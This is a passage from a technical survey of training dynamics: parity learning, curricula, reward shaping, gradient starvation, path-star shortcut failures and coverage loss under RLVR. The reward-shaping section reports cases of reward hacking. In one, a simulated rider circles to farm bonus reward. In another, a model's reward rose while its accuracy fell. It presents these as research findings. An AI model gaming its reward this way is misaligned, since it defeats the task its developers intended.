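The signal is weak and fades quickly as k grows. The gap between the two correlations is about n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. For 30 bits, ignoring constants, that means 27,000 examples for a four-bit parity and 20 trillion for a ten-bit one. The result is therefore compatible with that of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, whose randomly chosen parities typically involve about half the bits. Hidden progress makes small parities learnable with close to the least computation that theory allows for learning from noisy averages, but large ones remain impractical. The proof for ordinary two-layer networks also needs special starting weights and enormous batches, whereas some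 experiments worked with one example at a time.

Still, the finding weakens any argument that concludes from a flat score alone that the intermediate capability isn't forming. Marosi and Antal's chess models are another reason for caution, since they scored near the floor on responding to check even though some were closer to learning it than others.

### Easier examples and labels for the steps

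A developer can keep the same goal and change the training examples. Suppose each bit is +1 with probability 90% instead of 50%, so that its average is 0.8. For y = x₁x₂x₃, the covariance between y and a relevant bit is now 0.8² − 0.8⁴, or about 0.23, while for an irrelevant bit it is zero. With uniform inputs, both are zero. The learner can use the easier, biased inputs to find which bits matter, then move on to uniform inputs. A sequence in which earlier tasks prepare the learner for later ones is called a curriculum.

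*A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) proves that, with a curriculum and an unusually large learning rate, SGD can train a two-layer network to learn parities of k out of d bits using computation that grows only polynomially with d. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) removes the need for the large learning rate and makes the comparison stricter by using the same data with and without a curriculum. Less than 1/d⁴ of the examples consisted mostly of +1s. A network that trained on those first needed on the order of d steps, while one that trained on all the examples in random order needed at least on the order of d². For 100 bits, that is roughly 100 steps against 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

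They proved the lower bound only for training with noise added to the gradients. They don't expect plain SGD to do better, but no known technique gives such a bound for it. Sorting the examples only requires counting the −1s, not knowing which bits matter. But someone has to know which inputs are easy. For parity, these are obviously the ones with few −1s, but for most tasks it is much less obvious.

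Developers can also label the intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a task from k small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down, where the correct answer was the parity of the k slopes. One network looked at each image and a second combined the results. Training both on the final answer alone became much slower as k grew, until there was no visible progress after 20,000 training steps. Adding a second objective, which told the first network the slope in each image, produced much better results in 2,500 steps. With only the final answer, the gradient was noisier and carried less information. Here too, the developers knew which intermediate step to supervise.

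### Paying for progress without changing the goal

In reinforcement learning, the direct remedy is reward shaping, which adds reward for intermediate progress to a task that otherwise rewards only the final result. But the learner may collect the extra reward instead of finishing the task.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to keep its balance and reach a goal at the same time. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the part that led away.

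The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with a row of four positions and a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the final move into the goal, which gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move forward, one step forward and one step back together earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so an agent can earn more by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

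The remedy is to charge for moving away exactly what the rider earned for moving closer. The same trip then earns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, just as it did before there was any bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

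F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay. For a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The first term on the right is 0 if the task ends in a state with a potential of 0, and it shrinks towards 0 if the task never ends and γ is below 1. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started.

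Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following some fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions). Shaping changes this total to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action available in s loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Since this holds for every policy, a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues showed that no other form of bonus guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the task.

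The theorem guarantees that the bonus won't change which policy is best, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning. For a learner that keeps a table of estimates, as in Q-learning, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting with estimates that are higher by Φ(s). The potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is. The ideal guess is each state's true value under the best policy, which would make learning easy, but the designer would need to have solved the task already to know it. A poor guess can mislead the learner. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, a potential based on straight-line distance would leave the correct route optimal but still draw an untrained learner into the dead ends.

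Rough guesses sped up learning on the small grids that Ng and colleagues tested, including one where the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order. On a much larger problem, a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based rewards were only marginally faster than ordinary shaping, but much less sensitive to how large the designer made them.

### Binary rewards, partial credit and hints in language models

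The same difficulty arises when training language models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks each answer and, in the simplest case, gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so a group with no correct answers provides no training signal.

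Partial credit gives such a model something to learn from. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that is rare in public code. They ran each program against five tests and gave reward in proportion to the number it passed, plus a bonus for passing all five. In a second version of the training, they started half the prompts with two worked examples, then steadily reduced that share to zero.

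| Training | Valid Q code | Average share of tests passed | Problems fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Partial credit | 89.1% | 27.3% | 5.0% |
| Partial credit and worked examples | 80.9% | 43.0% | 26.3% |

With partial credit alone, the model learned to write valid code and pass some tests, but it rarely solved a whole problem. The worked examples raised the number of solved problems fivefold, even though Agashe and colleagues tested the model without them. The untrained model solved 0.4% of problems when given examples in its prompt, so the benefit came from training with them. Both versions used partial credit, so the comparison doesn't show how well a purely binary reward would have worked.

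On five small reasoning tasks, worked examples improved GRPO's results for both models tested. With another training algorithm, they helped on three of the tasks but hurt on two. Accuracy on one of those two, matrix manipulation, fell from 8.7% to 1.7%.

Partial credit also brings back the bicycle problem. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma advises introducing partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero, and making the reward depend on correctness once the model starts exploiting the extra components. These two pieces of advice are in tension, because a model that never produces a correct answer can't learn from a reward that strictly requires one.

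Hints avoid this conflict because they leave the reward alone and change how often the model succeeds. A model that finds a certain solution once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 samples to see it, but only about 20 if naming the right technique raises the chance to one in 20. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a binary reward and added short hints, such as "Pythagorean theorem", to some of its attempts. A small language model wrote the hints without having to solve the problems. Another training step transferred what the trained model learned with hints to prompts without them.

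With eight samples per problem, this method averaged 48.9% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO averaged 45.4% with eight samples, 48.7% with 32 and 45.1% with 64, so extra sampling eventually stopped helping. Randomly chosen hints worked better than the ones ranked best for each problem. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hints help mainly by making the model try different approaches. The method therefore suits a model that already knows the techniques but seldom uses them, while a hint that names a theorem is unlikely to help a model that has never learned it.

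## When an easy shortcut uses up the training signal

A network has nothing to learn from when all its attempts score equally badly, and it can also run out of training signal when its attempts are already good. If it can get the right answers from a simple cue, little error remains to train a harder ability that would produce the same answers. This doesn't lower the network's current score, but it might hurt performance on a later goal that needs the harder ability.

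### How a solved example stops teaching

The effect is visible in the logistic loss, a standard loss for choosing between two classes. Let y be the correct answer, +1 or −1, and f the network's output. The margin m = y·f is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient for any weight w is

−σ(−m) · y · ∂f/∂w, where σ(−m) = 1/(1 + e^m)

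The factor σ(−m) sets how much an example counts. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5, whichever feature produced the margin. Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and nearly all the cows in its training photos stand on grass. Once the background alone produces a margin of 5, the gradient for the weights that could learn to detect a hump is about 75 times smaller than at the start. A photo of a cow on sand still counts fully, but if there are only a few of these, the network can memorise them.

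*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues defined it formally in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). In their analysis, each feature j has a strength s_j in the training data, and the trained network's response z_j measures how much its outputs rely on that feature. Feature i starves feature j if dz_j/d(s_i²) < 0, meaning that the network relies less on feature j when feature i is stronger. For very wide networks, whose output is almost a linear function of their weights, they proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when the two are slightly mixed across the training examples.

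One small demonstration used a network trained to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When the data were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisers didn't change this.

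Their remedy adds a penalty on the network's squared outputs, (λ/2)·Σf², where λ sets the penalty's strength. This keeps margins small, so examples continue to affect training after the network has learned the easy feature. They tested it by training a network to sort images of handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The colour of a digit matched its label 80 or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% in the test. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images.

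The network trained with the penalty learned shape as well as the colour cue. Both networks scored 9.4% on coloured images with the digits removed, so both had learned the cue. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a book of chess games in which red arrows mark the best moves. Once a network has learned to follow the arrows, training no longer pushes it to learn chess, although every page contains the information it would need. The researchers object to the network's failure to learn chess and see no harm in its learning the arrows.

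The problem also appears in a set of celebrity photographs, where only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. A network trained to recognise blond hair was right 94.6% of the time overall but 40.4% of the time on blond men, its worst group. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%. It needed four settings tuned for this task, and in the digit experiment the researchers tuned it on the test conditions. The results therefore show that the network could have learned the neglected feature, but not that a developer who doesn't know what is missing would find the right settings.

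Starvation can also help. If the easy feature remains reliable after training, ignoring weaker ones protects the network from fitting noise.

### Better training scores and less useful features

A related problem appears when a network trained on one task is reused for another. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50, then a standard image network, to sort ImageNet photos into 1,000 classes, using nine different loss functions. They then froze each network and trained simple classifiers on the features in its last hidden layer to classify images from eight other datasets. Class separation in the table ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the features of images in the same class are closer together relative to those of images in general.

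| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Accuracy on car models | Accuracy on food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy (the usual loss) | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% | 72.7% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.60 | 48.3% | 68.1% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 62.0% |

The usual loss gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine, but its features transferred best to most of the other image sets. The other eight improve accuracy by pulling images of the same class together, which discards differences within the class. A network that maps all sports cars to nearly the same point recognises sports cars well, but its features do little to help tell one model of sports car from another. This mechanism is different from starvation.

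Kornblith and colleagues adjusted this trade-off by changing only the temperature in the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.08 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% but reduced transfer accuracy on car models from 62.9% to 25.7%. Most of the drop in transfer accuracy came at temperatures above 0.04, where ImageNet accuracy had stopped improving.

The better-scoring loss functions hurt transfer mostly when the features were frozen. When the researchers let the whole network continue training on each new task, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine loss functions. The networks differed mainly in their last few layers, which further training changes anyway. So the better-scoring loss functions hid or discarded useful distinctions near the output, but the earlier layers could still support them. Kornblith and colleagues note that larger datasets with more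 classes might reduce the trade-off.

### A path with only one hard step

Language models are a starker case because their training method can itself create the shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows this with a task on path-star graphs, in which several separate arms extend from a start node. The model receives a shuffled list of the graph's edges, the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm, and must output the path from start to goal.

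In a graph with the arms 3→8→1→5 and 3→6→9→2, where the start is 3 and the goal is 2, the correct output is 3, 6, 9, 2. Standard training uses teacher forcing, meaning the model predicts each token (here, a node) with all the correct earlier tokens in its input.

| Correct path so far | Next node | Easiest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | Trace back from the goal: 2, then 9, then 6 |
| 3, 6 | 9 | Look up the edge that leaves 6 |
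| 3, 6, 9 | 2 | Look up the edge that leaves 9 |

Only the first step requires the model to work out which arm leads to the goal. After that, each node has a single outgoing edge, so the model can find the next node with a simple lookup. Once the model has learned the lookup, its predictions of the later nodes have almost no error, so they don't help it learn to trace the path back from the goal.

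The model must then learn the whole procedure from the first node alone, and it predicts that node correctly only if every step of the trace is right. If a model had ten candidate operations for each of four steps, it would face 10,000 combinations, with no feedback for getting only some of the steps right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the search grows exponentially with the number of steps. They acknowledge that the search would be much shorter for a model already inclined to repeat the same operation at each step.

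The models were trained on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model from 2019, under three kinds of training. Arm lengths include the start node.

| Graph | Standard training | Training without the correct earlier nodes | Standard training on the reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
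| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Models trained the standard way did no better than picking an arm at random, even though they fitted their training data perfectly. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. A small transformer trained from scratch and Mamba, a different kind of network, failed in the same way.

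If training replaces the correct earlier nodes with dummy tokens, the lookup no longer works. This restores a staircase like the one that made parity learnable. The node next to the goal is one backward lookup away, the one before it is two, and learning each node makes the next easier. The model did learn the later nodes first. But this objective is hard to satisfy. The small models failed on all but the simplest graph, and GPT-2 Large failed when the arms had 20 nodes. Reversing the path makes every step a lookup and works in almost every case, but the developer has to know that the problem is easier backwards.

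The shortcut doesn't seem to interfere with learning the first node directly. Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to output only that node, which removes the shortcut, and it still did no better than guessing. Frydenlund (2024) found the same in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*. The shortcut does harm by removing the training signal that the rest of the path could have provided for learning the first node.

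That suggests another repair, supplying smaller versions of the problem. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, let the goal be any node along the arm during training, not just the last one, so some examples needed only a short trace. Small models learned the original task this way with standard training, even though the lookup was still available. Training on arms of varying length also worked. Frydenlund concludes that the failure is fragile and unlikely to carry over to complex tasks, which usually contain simpler parts.

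All the repairs stopped working as the graphs grew, and with settings closer to the original experiment, varying the goal succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. Frydenlund's models also struggled to trace an arm even when they had identified one of its ends, so the difficulty may come more from following edges backwards than from planning.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction keeps the ordinary objective and adds outputs that predict the token after next, and sometimes several more, from the same input. In the example above, a model with only node 3 in its input must now predict both 6 and 9. It can't find 9 by looking up the edge that leaves 6, because 6 isn't in the input yet. But 9 is one step back from the goal, so the extra prediction rewards the first step of the trace.

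Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), using graphs with two arms of five nodes. With standard training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used, and larger models did no better. Training the models to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. The models still produced one token at a time when tested, so the benefit came from training. In a simplified two-layer model, they proved that the extra prediction gives the first layer its own signal to find the goal, after which the second layer can find the node before the goal.

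They also tried a tree that branches at every node on the path, which makes the lookup useless. Standard training now improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with standard training to 28.2% with two-token prediction and 87.5% with seven. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

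### From small graphs to large models

Adding data or parameters has not fixed the path-star failure, but next-token training does less harm as the tasks become less artificial. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies open-ended tasks where the model must produce something new. In one, a model learns which children belong to which parent in an invented graph, then has to generate new triples of two siblings followed by their parent. The efficient plan is to choose the parent first. But when a next-token learner predicts the parent, both siblings are already in its input, so it only has to find the node they share. It then learns to predict the second sibling from the first, which can take on the order of m·n² examples for m parents with n children each, compared with m·n if it had learned to choose the parent first.

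This makes learning inefficient but not impossible. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the share of outputs that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data. For Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, training on several tokens at once raised this share nearly fivefold on the sibling task and a similar one with triangles. An 86-million-parameter transformer gained much less or nothing. On real news summaries, larger GPT-2 models trained this way produced slightly more varied text at the same quality on one dataset, but on another the difference was not always noticeable.

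Many large models now use multi-token prediction in pretraining, including DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Their use of it doesn't prove that it repairs planning, because the extra predictions also let a model generate text faster. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) compared standard multi-token prediction with next-token prediction on general web text, using models of four sizes from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The multi-token models were slightly worse at predicting the next token at every size. At the largest size, both methods averaged about 56.8% on general tests. After further training on mathematics and code, the multi-token model did slightly better on school word problems (48.6% against 47.7%) and worse on harder mathematics (23.2% against 24.8%).

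Some of this weakness comes from how the extra objective works. Teoh found that about 80% of its gradient in the shared part of the network came from a noisy component that interfered with next-token learning. Without that component, the 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 57.3% on the general tests and matched or beat next-token training on the mathematics and code tests. The gains were still far smaller than on path-star graphs. *KORMo* (2025), which describes an open Korean language model, reports a small pretraining comparison in which multi-token prediction did better than next-token prediction on some tasks and worse on others.

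The complete failure has so far appeared only in constructed tasks where the shortcut covers every step but one and the training data contain no smaller versions of the problem. Ordinary text seldom meets both conditions. A model that writes out its reasoning can also avoid the problem by tracing the path back from the goal before it answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same failure would affect story writing, where an author may need to plan the resolution before writing the conflict, but they didn't test this or any very large model.

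## When reinforcement learning removes a model's rare correct solutions

On the path-star graphs, a shortcut kept models from learning an ability. Training can also remove an ability a model already has, even while its score rises. Language models are well suited to studying this because developers train them in stages and can compare a model before and after each stage.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which produces the base model. In post-training, they adapt it to particular uses with worked examples, reinforcement learning or both. For mathematics and programming they often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which usually makes a model's first answer much more accurate. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR also removes solutions that the base model found only occasionally, and whether it can add abilities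 that the base model lacked.

### How GRPO updates a model

GRPO is short for group relative policy optimisation. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to each possible next token. Each update has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, usually 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. The advantage of answer i is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s, where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's mean reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards.
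4. The algorithm changes the weights to make every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely. It limits how far one update can push each token's probability.

If four of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has −1. If only one is correct, it has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer has −0.38. Training therefore reinforces a rare correct answer strongly, but only if one appears in the group. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

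### Counting the problems a model can solve at all

Researchers measure what a model can do in several attempts with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The benchmark score is the average over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for a large k approximates coverage, the share of problems the model can solve at all.

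RLVR is meant to raise pass@1, but it can lower coverage at the same time. Suppose a model solves problem A half the time and problem B 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 25.5%. Its average pass@256 is about 96%, because in 256 attempts it almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B. If training raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers it on B to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

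Coverage is useful when something, such as a set of software tests, can pick out the correct answer. It also affects later training, since a reward can't reinforce a solution that the model never produces.

### How a rare solution can disappear

The formula also gives the chance that a group contains no correct answer, (1 − p)^8 for a group of eight.

| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | No correct answer in a group of 8 | At least one correct answer in 256 |
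|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% | 40% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 92% |
| 5% | 66.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 43.0% | Over 99.9% |

If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, it can nearly always find the answer within 256 attempts, but 92.3% of its training groups for that problem contain no correct answer and so provide no training signal. Over 20 passes through the training set, only one or two groups would contain a correct answer to that problem.

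Meanwhile, updates from easier problems also change what the model writes on this one, because all problems share the same weights. If they strengthen its usual wrong approach, the 1% chance of a correct answer may shrink to almost nothing before training ever reinforces one. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes this failure to missing evidence rather than to rewards for wrong answers, which GRPO never gives. Zhou adds that training on the exact average over all possible answers would strengthen a correct solution however rare it was. On this account, training loses the correct solution because it estimates the objective from a few samples, not because of the objective itself.

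Training can also narrow the range of correct solutions a model produces for a single problem. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a small simulation of GRPO with three correct outputs. The model samples the most likely correct output most often, so GRPO reinforces it most, and that output eventually gets nearly all the probability. Accuracy and pass@k don't measure this loss, but a later problem might need one of the methods that training made rare.

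### Evidence that coverage shrinks

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the first systematic comparison of models before and after RLVR, following narrower observations by two other groups. They tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

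In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. On the AIME24 competition problems, the trained model solved almost none that the base model couldn't. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions outperformed its base model at every k they tested.

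To see which problems a model loses the ability to solve, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and repeated the training three times.

| Omni-MATH test problems | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with base anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| pass@16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| pass@64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
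| pass@256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

GRPO more than doubled accuracy and barely changed pass@256. However, in a separate analysis of 3,000 problems, Zhou looked at those that the base model solved in under 10% of attempts but had a reasonable chance of solving at least once in 256. Pass@256 on these problems fell by 39 points, and an average of 654 of them went from solved to unsolved.

Base anchoring, the method in the last column, samples eight answers to each problem from a frozen copy of the base model. If at least one is correct, the model trains on the problem with ordinary GRPO. If none is, the method leaves out the reward and penalises the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities on that problem. This cut the number of lost problems from 654 to 91. The penalty helps preserve solutions the model can already produce, but it can't teach the model new ones.

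Zhou also tried simpler remedies, running each once. Penalising movement away from the base model on every problem reduced the 39-point loss to 18 points, but accuracy fell to 23.8%. Leaving the protected problems out of training reduced the loss to 12 points. This is some evidence against the idea that training on other problems causes most of the loss, because leaving out the protected problems should then have made little difference.

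The size of the loss is also uncertain. Zhou counts 201 problems lost across all 3,000 but 654 lost among the rarely solved ones alone, and these figures can't both be right. Losing 654 of 3,000 problems would also lower pass@256 by about 22 points unless the model gained many others, and Zhou reports almost no gains on problems beyond the base model's reach. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact figures because it was the same in all three runs. The study is a workshop paper on one model family and covers only mathematics. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, coverage (pass@256) rose from 96.2% to 97.2%.

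### Entropy collapse

Policy entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is 0.69 when two tokens each have a 50% chance, and 0.06 when one has 99% and the other 1%. Entropy usually falls sharply during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a drop researchers call entropy collapse. The model then gives much the same answer every time, so extra attempts add little.

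Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a regular relationship between entropy H and performance R:

R = −a·e^H + b

Here a and b are constants fitted to the results. Performance rises as entropy falls, but it can't exceed b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero. Across 11 models, Cui and colleagues found that in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual improvement.

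Entropy keeps falling under GRPO because most of the tokens it rewards were already likely, and making them likelier concentrates the probabilities. Reinforcing rare tokens would spread the probabilities out.

Cui and colleagues responded by limiting updates on the tokens that contribute most to this effect. According to their *Recipe* page (2025) for verl, a library for training language models, the better of their two methods raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% with ordinary GRPO to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The formula therefore describes training without such limits, not a fixed limit on the model.

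Some of the fall in entropy comes from the upper limit on changes to a token's probability, rather than from learning what is correct. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, even with random rewards, this limit lowers entropy, while the lower limit raises it. Developers can therefore slow the fall by adjusting the two limits.

But low entropy accounts for only part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling random enough to match the base model's entropy, the trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Added randomness spreads probability over everything the model might write, including wrong answers, so it can't selectively restore a solution that training has suppressed.

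The risk of losing rare correct solutions is greater when the reward comes from the model's own answers. Test-time reinforcement learning needs no answer key because it rewards the model for giving the most common answer among its samples. If that answer is wrong, the correct one can disappear from the samples early in training. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, added a bonus for rare answers while training a small model on MATH-500. The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples and raised pass@32, but it lowered pass@1.

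### Training on problems the model already solves

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, put much of the blame on continuing to train on problems that the model can already solve. Their argument starts from how much a small increase in p adds to pass@k:

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

Pass@k rises with p, the probability that a single sample is correct. For pass@1 the rate of increase is always 1, so the same gain in p raises pass@1 equally on every problem. For pass@256 the rate is 256 when p is close to zero, about 20 when p is 1%, and practically zero when p is 12.5%, the success rate suggested by one correct answer in eight. Once a problem has produced one success in a group of eight, more training on it can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model's probabilities and reduce its chances of solving other problems.

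Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs. The share of training spent on problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

One of Zhou's control runs shows the same pattern. After 300 updates, the model had reached 25.0% accuracy and a pass@256 of 70.2%, above the base model's pass@256. After 1,000 updates, accuracy was still 25.0%, but pass@256 had fallen to 68.4%.

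Yuan and colleagues also tracked individual problems through training. Early on, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, but it later lost the ability to solve a larger number. A fall in total coverage can therefore hide real gains. Some of the changes in both directions will be luck, though, because a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

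A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the choice of problems matters. When Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. GRPO gets no learning signal from such problems, but this version of training gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which made it less likely and left more probability for other answers. Training only on problems with more successes lowered pass@256.

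They turned this into a method that weights each problem by how much it could still add to coverage. On OlympiadBench, it kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, lowered it to 68.7%. The only large gain over the base model was on AIME 2025, from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three problems out of 30. Its single-attempt accuracy was slightly lower than GRPO's. These results suggest that the method is better at preventing losses in coverage than at adding to it.

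Results on easy benchmarks are less consistent. In this study, GRPO lowered pass@256 on MATH-500 from 96.2% to 93.0%, whereas in Zhou's, pass@256 rose slightly. The two studies used different versions of Qwen, and a base model that already solves almost every problem in a benchmark has little coverage to gain.

### The same reward with a different optimiser

If checking final answers were enough to cause the loss of rare correct solutions, any method that optimised the same reward should suffer from it. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with evolution strategies in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. This method makes many copies of a model, slightly alters each copy's weights at random, scores the copies, and moves the original model's weights in the directions that scored well. They used 32 alterations per update and gave GRPO the same amount of computation.

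Three models trained on school word problems and a fourth on harder mathematics. The table gives average scores on six varied tests for the first three models and on four mathematics tests for the fourth. Each cell shows pass@1 followed by pass@32.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0%, 80.2% | 42.9%, 79.9% | 41.5%, 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1%, 78.6% | 47.1%, 77.0% | 45.9%, 80.4% |
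| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1%, 83.0% | 61.0%, 81.5% | 59.6%, 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7%, 77.4% | 52.9%, 78.0% | 49.9%, 78.9% |

For the first three models, GRPO lowered both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies produced higher average pass@32 than GRPO for all four models, but their accuracy gains were smaller, and accuracy fell slightly for the 7-billion-parameter model. Weaker training doesn't fully explain the difference, because weaker GRPO training should leave Llama's pass@32 between 77.0% and 78.6%, while evolution strategies raised it to 80.4%.

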